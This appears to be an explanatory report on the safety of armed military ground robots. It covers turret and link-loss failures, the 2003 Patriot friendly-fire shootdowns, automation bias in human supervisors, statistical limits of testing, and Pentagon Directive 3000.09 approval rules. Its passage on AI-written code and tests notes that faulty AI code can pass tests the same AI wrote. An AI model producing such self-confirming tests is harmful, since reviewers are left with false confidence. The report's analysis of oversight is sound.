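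At Lohatlha, the crew had already resumed firing, so a single fault in the direction of the gun was enough to turn its fire on its own side. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* was therefore too optimistic when it argued, during the SWORDS affair, that a robot would need a long sequence of malfunctions to do this.

Suppose a robot's turret swings by itself once in 1,000 hours of use and its gun is firing 1 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, a swing during a burst happens once in 100,000 hours. But recoil puts the greatest strain on a turret's gears, so a worn part is most likely to break while the gun is firing. In the worst case, every swing happens during a burst, and the rate is once in 1,000 hours.

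A turret that turns at 60 degrees a second can go from the edge of its permitted sector to pointing at soldiers 10 degrees outside it in a sixth of a second, which is faster than anyone can react. A robot therefore needs a switch on the turret ring that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrel leaves the sector. The switch should respond to the barrel's actual direction, whatever the software has ordered.

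### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system, not a ground robot. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and a crew in a control station decides whether to launch a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that they also appear to have hit nine Iraqi missiles, which would mean 2 of the 11 objects they hit were friendly aircraft. In a third incident, a Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

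In the Tornado case, the software misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired on the software's recommendation. They believed they were defending themselves, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, which made this mistake more likely. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view.

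The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person approved the shot, but all their information about the target came from the system that had misidentified it.

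According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise". Earlier exercises had shown that Patriot could positively identify too few aircraft.

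An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) urged crews to operate the system manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defence, an autonomous unit is usually one that has lost contact with its headquarters, so the second recommendation was probably about communications as much as automation.

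A robot's operator could be in a similar position, with an alert marked "fighter", a few seconds to decide and no other view of the scene. But the Patriot crew thought a missile was about to kill them, while a robot's operator usually risks only the robot, so an army can train him to wait.

### Why supervisors miss mistakes

People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have good reason to doubt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that people were "in the loop" in both Patriot shootdowns but did not understand how the system worked.

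*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports an experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues that used a simulated drone mission. Volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent before the advice to about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, after it.

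The volunteers were not soldiers, and the researchers deliberately made the task hard. But trained professionals make the same kind of mistake. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the first group. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were more than 20 percentage points lower. The trial was small and did not involve weapons, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had far more time than a gunner.

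A supervisor who stops paying attention can also miss problems that the machine does not report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that warned them of problems. Both groups could see the gauges equally well, but when the computer failed to give a warning, the students using it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same problems among students without it.

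More reliable software can make this worse by giving the operator less practice at finding mistakes. In the earlier trench example, one flag in 430 was wrong, so an operator would usually approve hundreds of correct flags before meeting a wrong one. A robot may also sit on watch for two or three days with nothing happening, and few people can watch an empty road attentively for even an hour.

Even an attentive operator sees only what the camera shows. A 5-degree lens covers a strip about 8.7 metres wide at 100 metres (2 × 100 × tan 2.5°). Someone running at 3 m/s from just outside the picture reaches its centre in about a second and a half. If the total delay is two seconds, an operator can see a target alone on the screen, fire, and hit someone who had not yet appeared.

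Jorge Rivero writes for the Modern War Institute that his bomb-disposal team in Afghanistan made up for its robot's poor view by raising a camera mast on a nearby armoured vehicle. Ukrainian crews use aerial drones in much the same way.

Watching several robots at once leaves less time for each decision. In 2010 Shay wrote that each robot needed its own operator. Suppose each robot sends ten alerts an hour at random times, and an operator needs 30 seconds to examine each alert. With one robot, the operator is busy about 8 per cent of the time (10 × 30 / 3,600). With six, the operator is busy 50 per cent of the time, so half of all new alerts arrive while the operator is examining another. In an attack, the alerts would bunch together and the delays would be much longer.

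### Approving a shot and vetoing one

A supervisor may have to approve each shot, or the gun may fire unless he vetoes the shot in time. Both arrangements put a human "in charge", but if he is distracted or the link fails, the gun still fires under the veto arrangement and doesn't when it needs his approval.

Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 civilians as targets. The operator is busy and misses 10 of the alerts. He examines the other 90 and recognises 80 per cent of the mistakes, so he wrongly accepts 18 civilians as targets. If the gun fires only with his approval, it fires at those 18. If it fires unless he vetoes, it also fires at the 10 he never looked at, for a total of 28.

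How useful either arrangement is depends on the time available. Suppose an operator already at the screen needs one second to notice an alert, three to study the picture, and one to decide and press a button. With half a second of link delay, the response takes 5.5 seconds.

| Time from alert to shot | If the operator must approve | If the operator can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | He presses without looking, or the robot holds fire | The gun fires before he can stop it |
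| 10 seconds | He has time for one look | He has time for one look, if he is not busy |
| 60 seconds | He can use another camera or ask on the radio | The same, if he is not busy |

In the two-second case, the veto takes effect 3.5 seconds after the first shot, when a gun firing ten rounds a second has already fired 35 rounds. The Department of Defense directive requires that a supervisor be able to terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is workable for a gun shooting at a swarm of drones, where stopping after the first mistake limits the damage. Against a single person, the first few rounds can do all the damage, so a veto is useful only if it works before the gun fires.

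If an army punishes operators for missed targets but seldom investigates wrongful shots, operators will learn to approve shots quickly. Requiring their approval will then offer little more protection than letting them veto a shot.

Real attacks suggest that haste contributes to mistakes even when a person makes the whole decision. Devitt and colleagues report that most of the Saudi-led coalition's mistaken attacks on hospitals in Yemen occurred during "dynamic targeting", in which forces choose targets at short notice. The American strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan also occurred during dynamic targeting. But extra time is not enough by itself. The Patriot crew had a minute but lacked independent information to consider in that time.

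### When supervision works

The most famous success of human supervision came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

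Petrov's situation differed from the Patriot crew's because he had some reason to doubt the machine, other sensors could check its report, and the system could not launch anything unless people acted. The Ukrainian crew that spotted the cardboard sign also had a second view and a weapon that would not fire without a command.

These are only anecdotes, and nobody keeps a similar record of the alarms that supervisors wrongly believed. The 97 per cent figure from the flight simulator is better evidence because it has a comparison group. It shows that people can be very good at noticing faults when they do the monitoring themselves. The challenge is to keep them that alert once software does most of the monitoring.

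Good supervision depends on the organisation as well as individual skill. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's policies for Patriot with the Navy's for its shipboard Aegis system. Even so, in 1988 the crew of the Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members mistakenly reported that it was descending towards them.

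Interface design can help operators avoid following a robot's wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI. Those who had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. A robot's designers could apply this by having the operator say what he sees before the screen shows the label "fighter". This would take a few seconds, so it suits a robot guarding a road much better than one under attack by a drone.

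The display should also show how old the picture is, so that the operator knows how far people may have moved. A wide view shown beside the narrow gun-camera view would reveal someone running towards the line of fire. The American directive already requires the interface to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. On an armed robot, a large, permanent "will fire unless stopped" message would make a veto mode hard to confuse with any other.

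CSET adds that an interface can lead even highly trained pilots into automation bias. It recommends common design standards and says existing users should be clearly warned whenever a design departs from those standards. Ukrainian units that write their own control software would have trouble following this advice. An operator who moves to another company may find that the same button does something different.

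Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This is true of the cameras, the turret switches and the number of operators an army has trained, but not of software that a unit can update overnight. Even easy changes may be unpopular. In the ingredient experiment, people least liked the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice.

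## What testing can show about rare failures

An army has to test a trigger lock or turret switch to know whether it will protect people. A fault that appears once in ten uses will show up on the first day of trials, but one that appears once in 10,000 uses may not show up until the vehicle is at the front. Firing after the vehicle has lost its link is likely to be one of these rare faults, and each stage of testing has a different chance of finding it.

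### Starting on paper

Engineers use a hazard analysis to look for faults before they build anything. Stolte and colleagues began theirs by listing everything their road-works truck was supposed to do. They asked how each function could go wrong and what harm could follow, then combined each harm with the situations in which it might occur. They rated these combinations and wrote safety goals.

One function of an armed robot is to fire on command. This function fails if the gun doesn't fire, fires late, fires without a command or keeps firing too long. Engineers can work out, without using any ammunition, that the gun might keep firing too long if the link drops during a burst.

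Analysis on paper is good at finding mistakes in the basic design, such as a gun that needs a message to stop firing or a turret without end-stops. It misses whatever the analysts fail to imagine. For example, one of the truck team's goals was that the anti-lock brakes must never activate by mistake. The team did not add the closely related goal that the brakes must work when needed until a later round.

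The researcher Johansson considers a list of hazards probably complete once experts have challenged every scenario without finding a new safety goal. That is a sensible place to stop, but it shows only that those experts could not think of any more. A computer can list the combinations more thoroughly, but someone would still have to judge each one by hand. A robot with 6 modes, 10 functions, 5 ways for each function to fail and 50 situations would have 15,000 combinations.

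### Rating one hazard

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E, engineers rate each hazard by choosing one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels. They then look up the combination in a table, which lists the risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low unless they have eliminated the hazard.

Severity is easy to judge here because anything that could kill even one person belongs in the top category, Catastrophic.

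Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes more work. Suppose that a robot loses its link 300 times in its service life with the gun armed, and that in one of every 1,000 such losses a fault would make the gun fire unless something blocked it. Suppose also that the trigger lock develops a hidden fault once in 1,000 days, as in the earlier example. If the crew tests the lock every morning, it will be out of action 0.05 per cent of the time.

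| Design | Chance that the gun fires after a lost link, over one robot's life | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | about 26 per cent | Occasional or higher | High |
| One lock, tested every morning | about 1 in 6,700 | Remote | Serious |
| Two independent locks, tested every morning | about 1 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium |
| No gun on the vehicle | none | Eliminated | Eliminated |

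Under the standard, a hazard that can kill is rated Medium at best unless the designers remove it. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard to "Eliminated".

The ratings are less precise than they look. If the crew tests a single lock only every 30 days, the chance is about 1 in 220. One engineer might call that "unlikely, but possible", making the risk Serious, while another might call it "likely to occur sometime", making the risk High. The standard therefore requires each programme to write down any numbers it attaches to these words.

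The risk rating also depends on the unit used for probability. The standard describes probability over the life of an item and generally treats "Improbable" as less than one in a million. A manufacturer who instead calculated it per lost link would get 1 in 2 million for the single lock and could claim a Medium risk without changing the vehicle.

Shared causes can also make the calculation far too optimistic. If one lost link in 100,000 results from an explosion that also fires the gun and wrecks both locks, the chance over the robot's life is about 1 in 330, and the second lock makes almost no difference.

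The standard ranks remedies by how well they work. The best is to remove the hazard, for example by driving to the position with the gun unloaded. Changes to the design come second, such as fire messages that expire after half a second, and added devices such as the trigger lock come third. Warning devices rank fourth, and signs, procedures and training come last. For a hazard that can kill, engineers should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone, so a rule that soldiers must stay out of the gun's way is not enough.

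The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes a short amendment called Change 1. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that it brings civilian harm into the standard. The Pentagon plan behind it called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. Covering civilian harm is useful because the older text dealt mainly with accidents, and a weapon can also harm civilians while working as designed. But the amendments Hales lists add only a definition, some wording in the foreword and one more example of a requirement, and they do not change the rating tables. A working group was planning a draft of a successor, 882F.

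### From the workbench to the front

Component tests come next. A rig that opens and closes the firing circuit once a second completes 30,000 cycles in a little over eight hours, so it can find even fairly rare faults caused by wear. Shaking the parts reveals loose wires and broken solder joints like those in the SWORDS robots. Component tests miss faults that arise between parts. If the gun maker and the chassis maker each expect the other to supply the link-loss timer, every part can pass its tests and the gun will still keep firing after the link is lost.

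A simulation can run the control software through a million lost links, dropping the signal at every possible moment of a burst of fire. This is the best way to find rare timing errors, such as a stop command that arrives while the software is changing modes. But even a million runs without a failure apply only to the simulated vehicle. If the programmers left out recoil, or a switch whose contacts weld together, the simulation will never show the failures these cause. Simulation is even less useful for testing target recognition, because simulated soldiers surrender only in the ways somebody thought to program.

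Range trials use the complete vehicle and live ammunition. Testers can cut the link in the middle of a burst, hundreds of times, instead of waiting for it to fail. Testers also find faults between components and delays that the simulation left out. Long, uneventful runs are useful too, since one SWORDS robot slid downhill only after testers had left it on a slope for two and a half hours. Range trials reveal much less about misidentification, because the gun fires at plywood targets and the crew knows what to expect.

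In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the robot against a team that tries to defeat it. These trials can show whether operators mistake one mode for another or approve every alert. They can also reveal tricks like those eight Marines used to get past a detector. The trials are expensive, so there are few of them, and testers can't let a loaded robot decide whether to shoot real people. Someone also has to act on the results. The Army took Patriot to Iraq even though earlier exercises had shown that it was weak at identifying aircraft.

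Monitoring after fielding can find gradual deterioration, changes in what soldiers wear and faults too rare to appear in any trial, but it often finds them too late. The South African board of inquiry found the sheared pins only after the deaths at Lohatlha. Military Standard 882 requires officials to decide again whether to accept a risk if field reports show that it is higher than they thought, but monitoring misses harm that nobody reports.

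### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Paragraph 1.2.a of Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" trials. These checks and trials must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, stay within its limits of time and area, and rarely fail. Section 3 sets out the detailed requirements for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of how the Pentagon buys it.

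Testers must look for behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw. They must repeatedly test the weapon's resistance to cyber attacks. They must also confirm that any AI in the weapon is robust "according to design requirements" and that programmers can quickly revise its algorithms using new data. After the first operational trials, the Pentagon must keep collecting data and retest the weapon when it changes, with automated tools wherever feasible.

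How much retesting an update needs depends on the weapon's "operating states". A robot's states might include "gun locked", "tracking" and "armed". A new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the robot moves between states may require new operational trials of the whole system. For example, an update that let the gun rearm itself when the link returned would create a dangerous new route from "gun locked" to "armed" without adding a state. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the retesting rule as covering changes caused by machine learning, so a robot that kept learning at the front would need to be retested repeatedly.

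These are good rules, but they are vaguest about the AI, which is the hardest part. The Department of Defense directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but it sets none itself. It calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that is not AI. For the AI, it calls for testable requirements that put the Pentagon's ethical principles into practice, which are much harder to write. If nobody writes a requirement about surrender, software that never recognises a surrender could meet all its design requirements. Realistic trials should expose this gap, but only if they include people surrendering.

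### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that testers cut the link during a burst 300 times and the gun stops every time. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but they can't say that it is zero. If the true rate were 1 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 300 clean trials in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), and any higher rate would make that result less likely.

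If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 per cent | 3 days |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1 month |
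| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 800 years |

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the testers would then need about 470 trials in total, with no more failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose an army's robots lose their link mid-burst a total of 100 times a day. About one gun a day would keep firing at a failure rate of 1 per cent, compared with about one every 100 days at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A month of trials without a failure would make a 1 per cent rate unlikely, but it could not establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

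Testers can need far fewer trials if the designers have divided the safeguards into parts that can be tested separately. Suppose the gun has two separate locks and each passes 300 tests without a failure. Each lock probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time, so if the locks fail independently, both fail together less than about once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). The testers can be more than 99 per cent confident of the combined figure, because two locks that each failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 0.24 per cent chance of passing all 600 tests (0.99⁶⁰⁰). Testing the gun as a whole would take 30,000 trials. However, testing each lock separately cannot establish that they fail independently.

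### Why real trials prove less

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of failure, but trials of a robot meet neither condition. Suppose the 300 trials took place over ten days, 30 a day. If failures depend on something that lasts all day, such as the temperature or the way a technician fitted a cable that morning, the testers have closer to ten independent trials. With ten, the bound is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Repeating exactly the same trial also adds little evidence about the software, which will usually respond to the same inputs in the same way.

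If only 10 of the 300 trials took place in freezing weather, the bound for freezing weather is also about 26 per cent, however well the other 290 went. A battlefield combines many such conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, and day or night make 120 combinations, so 300 trials spread evenly would cover each only two or three times.

An enemy who adapts is a bigger problem, because he helps to choose the situations the robot meets. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 makes the software fire at something it shouldn't. That scene has about a 74 per cent chance of never coming up in 30,000 random trials. But if the enemy discovers it by luck or by experiment, he can stage it every day, and the software will fail nearly every time. The failure rate measured in the trials, though correct for random scenes, doesn't predict how often the software will fail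 against this enemy.

For this kind of failure, measuring how hard the fault is to find is more useful. Testers could give a skilled team the robot and its software for a month, let them see the result of each attempt, and record how long they take to cause the first failure. The robot isn't ready if they need only an afternoon. A month without a failure is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a failure rate, because a real enemy will have more time and different ideas.

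Colijn and Podar argue that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure", and that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably. Their warning is fair for recognition software, which can meet an endless variety of scenes, but too broad for a trigger lock, which has so few possible states that engineers can test every one.

### When the product keeps changing

Wartime weapons also change much faster than testers can finish a long series of trials. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian company, makes the Buria, a grenade-launcher turret that fits on ground robots. According to News Anyway, citing a Business Insider interview, the company makes small changes to its products up to 20 times a month and releases a major update twice a year. Soldiers send it feedback around the clock. This speed is an advantage because the company can fix a fault while the soldiers who reported it are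 still using the turret.

Such frequent changes also leave little time to test each version. At ten trials a day, 300 trials take a month, and 20 changes in that month would leave an average of 15 trials for each version. Fifteen trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 18 per cent. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because the company was describing changes across all its products, and many of them may be to brackets and cables.

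After a change to the vehicle, earlier test results still hold for anything the change could not affect. A new recognition model invalidates the old false alarm rate but not the tests of a trigger lock on its own circuit. Mechanical changes can also invalidate results, since a heavier ammunition box, for example, changes how the turret swings.

Automated regression tests help to catch updates that break something. Programmers keep a collection of test cases, including one for every fault they have fixed, and the computer runs them all after each change. Running 5,000 cases might take one night. This is an easy way to keep an old fault from coming back, such as a programming error that restarts the link-loss countdown when no message has arrived. But it tests only for faults that somebody already knows about. Passing all 5,000 cases also doesn't show that the failure rate is below 3/5,000,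 because the programmers corrected the software until it passed those cases.

The Pentagon is building more of this testing into its software work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September 2026 instruction that requires automated systems for building and delivering software, with operational evaluations connected to them. Programmers may use AI to write code, but MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and that AI-generated tests need the same kind of review as human-written code. Reviewing the tests is especially important because if one AI model writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, and the faulty code will pass.

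An independent run-time check is a small program or circuit, separate from the main software, that compares every fire command with a few simple rules while the robot is in use. The gun stays locked unless the link is live, the barrel is inside its sector, the vehicle is inside its geofence and the operator has armed the gun. The main software can change 20 times a month while the check stays the same, so most of the evidence from testing the check remains valid.

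A run-time check is the better protection against a gun that fires after losing its link, because it can block the shot even if nobody foresaw the fault that caused it. It can do very little about misidentification, because no simple rule can determine whether a person on camera is surrendering, and a check complex enough to judge this would need as much testing as the software it checks.

### Who does the testing

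The Pentagon's independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 so that someone outside the services that buy weapons would evaluate them. Under Directive 3000.09, the director's office oversees the standards for realistic trials, but it approves test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight. A cheap ground robot bought in small batches might never come under that oversight, and the service that wanted the robot would then be largely responsible for evaluating it.

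The office has also become much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, which news reports said was about half its previous government staff. He argued that much of its work was redundant. The armed services have their own test agencies, so trials can continue, but fewer outsiders can question the results. The office had more than 200 programmes on its list in the years before the cut. Unless that list shrinks, the remaining 46 people will have at least four programmes each on average.

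New organisations are taking on some of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also create a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work with these machines every day will understand them well and can move quickly, but an organisation whose job is to get robots into service has a reason to be lenient when testing them.

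The Pentagon is also trying to reduce repeated reviews. A September 2026 memo on weapons that shoot down drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. It also allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders are to consider the danger of delay. This is reasonable for a gun aimed at drones, where delay can get people killed. It would be a poor model for a robot that fires at people, because twenty changes in a month could each look too small to matter but together produce a very different weapon.

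Ukraine's live-fire test, which only five of 13 manufacturers passed, is a good example of testing by users. The 3rd Assault Brigade helped to run it and had good reason to be strict, because it would have to fight with these machines. Frontline Robotics, by contrast, tested its Buria turret on the THeMIS robot in a joint exercise with Milrem, which makes the THeMIS. Such a test can show that the parts work together, but both companies had less reason to be strict because they had products to sell.

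### Combat as a test

Some officials regard combat as the best test. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in a letter of 19 October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They added that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

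They have a good case for radios, tracks and engines. No test range can reproduce a real enemy's jamming, or the 25,143 missions that Ukraine's ground robots carried out in August 2026. The Uran-9's trial in Syria showed that its control range was far shorter than its promoters had claimed. When a supply robot breaks down on a mission, the army usually loses a machine but learns from the failure.

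Combat reveals mechanical failures much better than it reveals attacks on the wrong people. A broken track is obvious, but a crew may never learn that the man its robot shot was a farmer, and may record him as an enemy fighter. Unless someone checks, the mistake may never appear in the record. Commanders also tend to send robots where they expect good results, so a good record in empty trenches doesn't show how the robots would perform in a village.

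Suppose an army wants to show from combat alone that its robot attacks the wrong person less than once in 1,000 engagements. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 3,000 engagements without such an attack. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, that many engagements will include three wrongful attacks on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. On a test range, these attacks would be on dummies instead of people. The average is three whatever rate the army chooses as its limit, because a stricter limit requires proportionately more engagements.

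Supporters can reply that soldiers go on dying during any delay, in jobs that a robot could do. This is a strong argument for sending remotely operated robots to the front quickly. It is a weaker argument for letting robots choose their own targets, since remote operation already takes the soldier out of the position. Misidentification also endangers civilians, who have no say in the trial.

An army can test recognition software in combat without letting it fire, by running it in the background while an operator makes every decision and recording what it would have done. Analysts can later compare its choices with the operator's. The operator's choice doesn't prove who the person was, so they would also need other evidence, such as drone footage or reports from troops who reached the spot. The method can't show how people would have reacted to the software's choices. But it exposes the software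 to real mud, smoke and deception, and the software's mistakes harm nobody as long as the operator doesn't see its advice. The army could set the required number of engagements without an error in advance, and restart the count whenever the recognition software changed.

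## Approval, limits and fault reporting in the field

After a robot passes its trials, somebody must still accept the remaining risk and decide how soldiers may use it. In the United States, the armed service that buys the robot usually does this. For some autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds a review by several of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Whether a robot needs that review depends mainly on whether an operator or the robot selects its targets, and whether those targets are people.

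### Three vehicles under the American rules

The Department of Defense directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to select targets by themselves. A vehicle whose software tracks people and alerts an operator, who aims and fires the gun, therefore needs no senior review. If the manufacturer adds such a mode, even one that soldiers would rarely use, the exemption no longer applies.

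In practice, the service developing the vehicle decides whether it is exempt, because the service chooses which weapons to submit for review. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. The directive calls for a written record of each exemption before development and again before fielding, but it does not require anyone outside the service to check that record. A service could therefore misclassify as semi-autonomous a turret that sweeps a wood for infantry, and the mistake might go unnoticed. Even an exempt weapon must undergo testing and a legal review, and the service must certify that its operators are trained.

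If the vehicle's gun shoots down explosive drones by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, the gun is an autonomous weapon. It is exempt too, under the clause for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets". This exemption is sensible because a drone may arrive within seconds and has nobody inside.

The clause is broader than this example, however. A similar exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers only "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, but the one for uncrewed vehicles has neither condition. Read literally, it could cover a robot that fires at an approaching lorry to protect itself, even though the lorry has a driver. The clause is also oddly narrow, since neither exemption covers a gun that defends a squad walking beside the robot, because soldiers on foot are not a vehicle or an installation.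 Exempting supervised fire at incoming drones and missiles, whomever they threaten, would solve both problems.

The exemption also depends on the operator being able to intervene, so a vehicle whose gun is meant to keep shooting at drones after the link fails needs senior approval. Without that approval, a robot equipped only with a jammer could still jam drones by itself after losing its link, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

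A gun that selects people as targets needs the senior review even if an operator supervises it, because the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target equipment. Three officials must approve the gun before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

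Before development, the officials check the design and the plans, including whether the weapon's targeting logic accounts for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they want evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. They must also confirm that a monitoring system is in place to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. Of these checks, monitoring is the most likely to catch a problem such as new winter uniforms, if the people doing it know what to look for.

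| Vehicle | Senior review? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator selects every target | No | It is at most semi-autonomous | Any mode in which the gun selects targets |
| The gun shoots at drones attacking the vehicle, and an operator can stop it | No | It is supervised and fires only at equipment to defend an uncrewed vehicle | A mode that works without supervision or fires at people |
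| The gun selects people | Yes, twice | No exemption covers people as targets | A waiver for urgent military need |

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's "human judgment" means that a person assesses the environment and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Approval therefore would not mean that a person decides each shot.

The waiver in the last row of the table lets the deputy secretary of defense alone set aside the senior review, which normally takes three officials. Any of the reviewing officials can request the waiver in cases of urgent military need. It does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

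A commander in the field may use a weapon only as the Pentagon approved it. He needs specific approval to modify it or use it in a way that would require senior review. A colonel with a drone-defence robot therefore cannot decide on his own to let it fire at infantry, even though he may well be technically able to.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive. By 4 December, no updated text had appeared, and there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued one. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest available.

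The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it. Even if the update is unpublished, the law requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Another law requires a yearly report to the committees, through 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. If that report were public, it would show how often officials use the senior review and how often they refuse approval.

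The memorandum could lead to either a looser or a stricter directive. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a new directive could treat the senior review as one. But the White House also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a robot that has lost its link, so a directive that applied this definition would have to restrict what such a robot may do.

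*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing review into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. It would also require weapons to let operators intervene and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. Investigators could use those records to find out why a gun fired at a particular person.

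The House version is weaker and mostly tells the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates the directive. By 17 November the two chambers had not agreed on a bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the Democrats won control of both chambers in the election.

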